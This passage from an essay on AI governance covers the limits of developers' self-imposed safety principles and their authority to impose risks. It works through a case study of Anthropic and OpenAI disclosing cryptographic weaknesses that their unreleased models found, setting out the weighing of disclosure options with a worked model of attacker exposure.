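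Saunders also describes how OpenAI adopted one such principle. The first draft of its Preparedness Framework included a "Critical" level of danger but did not specify whether OpenAI would release a model that reached it. A senior executive asked staff whether they couldn't imagine a situation where they would want to release one. Saunders and several colleagues argued that OpenAI should commit to not releasing High or Critical models unless it could reduce the risk, and the company agreed. But the chief executive still made the final decision on whether a model was safe enough, and could override the internal advisory group.

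The main weakness of self-imposed principles is that the company that makes them can also reinterpret or repeal them, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. Hare would allow this in principle, since new facts can justify a return to critical thinking, but in a race almost every decision feels exceptional. A company would be better protected against its own bias if repealing a principle required the consent of people with no financial stake, or if the change took effect only after the next model's release.

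### The authority to decide for everyone

Even a developer with perfect forecasts and no bias would be making decisions for people who never chose it. A doctor who operates on a competent patient without her consent wrongs her, even if the operation succeeds. Similarly, a company might correctly calculate that a risky release was best for humanity and still have no right to impose the risk.

In September 2026, Karpf argued that Amodei should not be the one to set the pace of AI. He believes Amodei is sincere, but says that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way. He thinks embedded evaluators without legal authority would resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse. He also cites Lina Khan's point that the Federal Trade Commission could already be much more aggressive in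 holding AI companies liable for harm.

Much of Karpf's case concerns conflicts of interest, which better evaluators and stricter principles might reduce. The objection from authority would remain even if those conflicts disappeared, and it applies to some decisions more than others. Anthropic needs nobody's permission to wait six weeks before training its own model, since waiting puts nobody in new danger and nobody has a right to a model that does not exist. It needs much more authority to expose the public to a serious risk. It also needs authority to make its competitors wait, so a joint slowdown should have public approval even if its effects would be good.

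Governments have a better claim to decide than companies do, but more than nine in ten people live outside the United States and had no vote for the officials who would regulate most frontier developers. Saunders treats legitimacy as a matter of degree. In his view, a company should seek authorization from as broad a group as circumstances allow, including people abroad where possible, and at the very least involve people without a conflict of interest. The company may sometimes need secrecy, but he would not accept a general fear of leaks to enemies as a sufficient reason for it. A company can often consult people about hypothetical cases before there is anything to keep secret.

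### The cryptography disclosure

In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed a real secret of this kind. In a joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, they said that each had independently discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptographic methods that keep internet traffic secure, while testing models it had not yet released. These weaknesses lie in the mathematics itself, so they had always existed. The companies promptly reported them to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

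The government had issued a warning three days earlier. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that three US agencies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The National Security Agency (NSA) told the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. The companies say these methods use different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. Both companies brought their own move forward by several years, to the first half of 2027.

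Anthropic had handled earlier discoveries differently. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described attacks on a newly designed digital signature scheme and on a weakened version of a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. Both decisions fit the principle that a developer should publish an attack if nobody relies on what it breaks, and otherwise warn people but keep the method secret.

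Obeying the law would not have given the companies enough guidance. California requires developers to report safety incidents, but a mathematical discovery made during a test is not an incident. Software engineers customarily tell a program's maker about a flaw privately and publish it later, often after 90 days. That works when one company can repair the program, but the mathematics cannot be repaired, so the affected methods would have to be replaced in systems all over the world.

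Individual calculation is more useful here than it is for a delay in training, because the order of the options doesn't depend on very precise estimates. Let *T* be the number of months until everyone has replaced the weak methods, and *q* the chance each month that attackers discover the weakness for themselves. The expected number of months in which they can use it is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[1-(1-q)^t\big]$$

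The table uses invented figures. It assumes that a warning makes people switch faster but also tells attackers that there is something to find.

| Option | Months until everyone has switched | Attackers' monthly chance of discovery | Expected months of exposure |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tell nobody | 60 | 1% | 15 |
| Warn, but withhold the method | 24 | 2% | 5 |
| Publish the method | 18 | They have it at once | 18 |

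Warning people while withholding the method is clearly best on these figures. It would be worse than silence only if the warning raised the attackers' monthly chance above about 9%, nine times what it was before. The companies may have had better figures, but they could see that a warning made sense without predicting the next decade of world politics.

Friedman could approve of the decision, since both companies depend on secure systems and would suffer if attackers broke into them. Heath's view better explains why they also had to warn others. A company that was among the first to know of the weakness could have profited by selling assets that depend on the affected methods before others learned of the danger. Heath would condemn this even if it were legal.

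The companies' duty to warn was also more than a duty to help. They did not create the weaknesses, but they built models that made the weaknesses easier to find, and similar models may let attackers find them too. The companies defend their testing by arguing that early discovery gives defenders time, and they cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries. That is a good reason to test models before releasing them. But building such models also increases the danger, so the companies were right to strengthen the safeguards meant to stop their models from developing new attacks, and they could not fairly have used Murphy's limit to excuse doing less.

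Neither company could have kept the secret on its own, because if either had published its method, the other's restraint would have been useless. They agreed on a common policy with the government's help, but the policy binds only the two of them. They acknowledge in their statement that American companies are not the only ones doing this research.

The decision is hardest to defend on the question of who had the authority to make it. Consulting a government was much better than deciding alone, and the need for secrecy and the specific danger were real, so Saunders could probably accept the decision to withhold the methods. But people everywhere rely on this cryptography, and one government had most of the say. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Britain's cybersecurity agency learned of the discovery from its American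 partner through classified channels. The British agency's chief technology officer confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, but referred questions about the reasons for secrecy to the NSA.

The NSA also has a conflict of interest. It protects American communications but intercepts foreign ones, so it could gain if people abroad kept using weak methods. Its public call for a faster switch is some evidence that it put protection first. Outsiders cannot check how it weighed the two, because they do not know which methods are affected or how serious the weaknesses are.

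The companies therefore have the most left to do to fulfil Rawls's duty to help create just institutions. They could ask governments to agree on a procedure before the next discovery. It would specify whom a developer must tell, how soon allied and other affected countries learn of the discovery, and who reviews the decision to keep a method secret. A reviewer with no intelligence role would reduce the NSA's conflict of interest. Setting a date to reconsider publication would keep the method from staying secret after the danger has passed.
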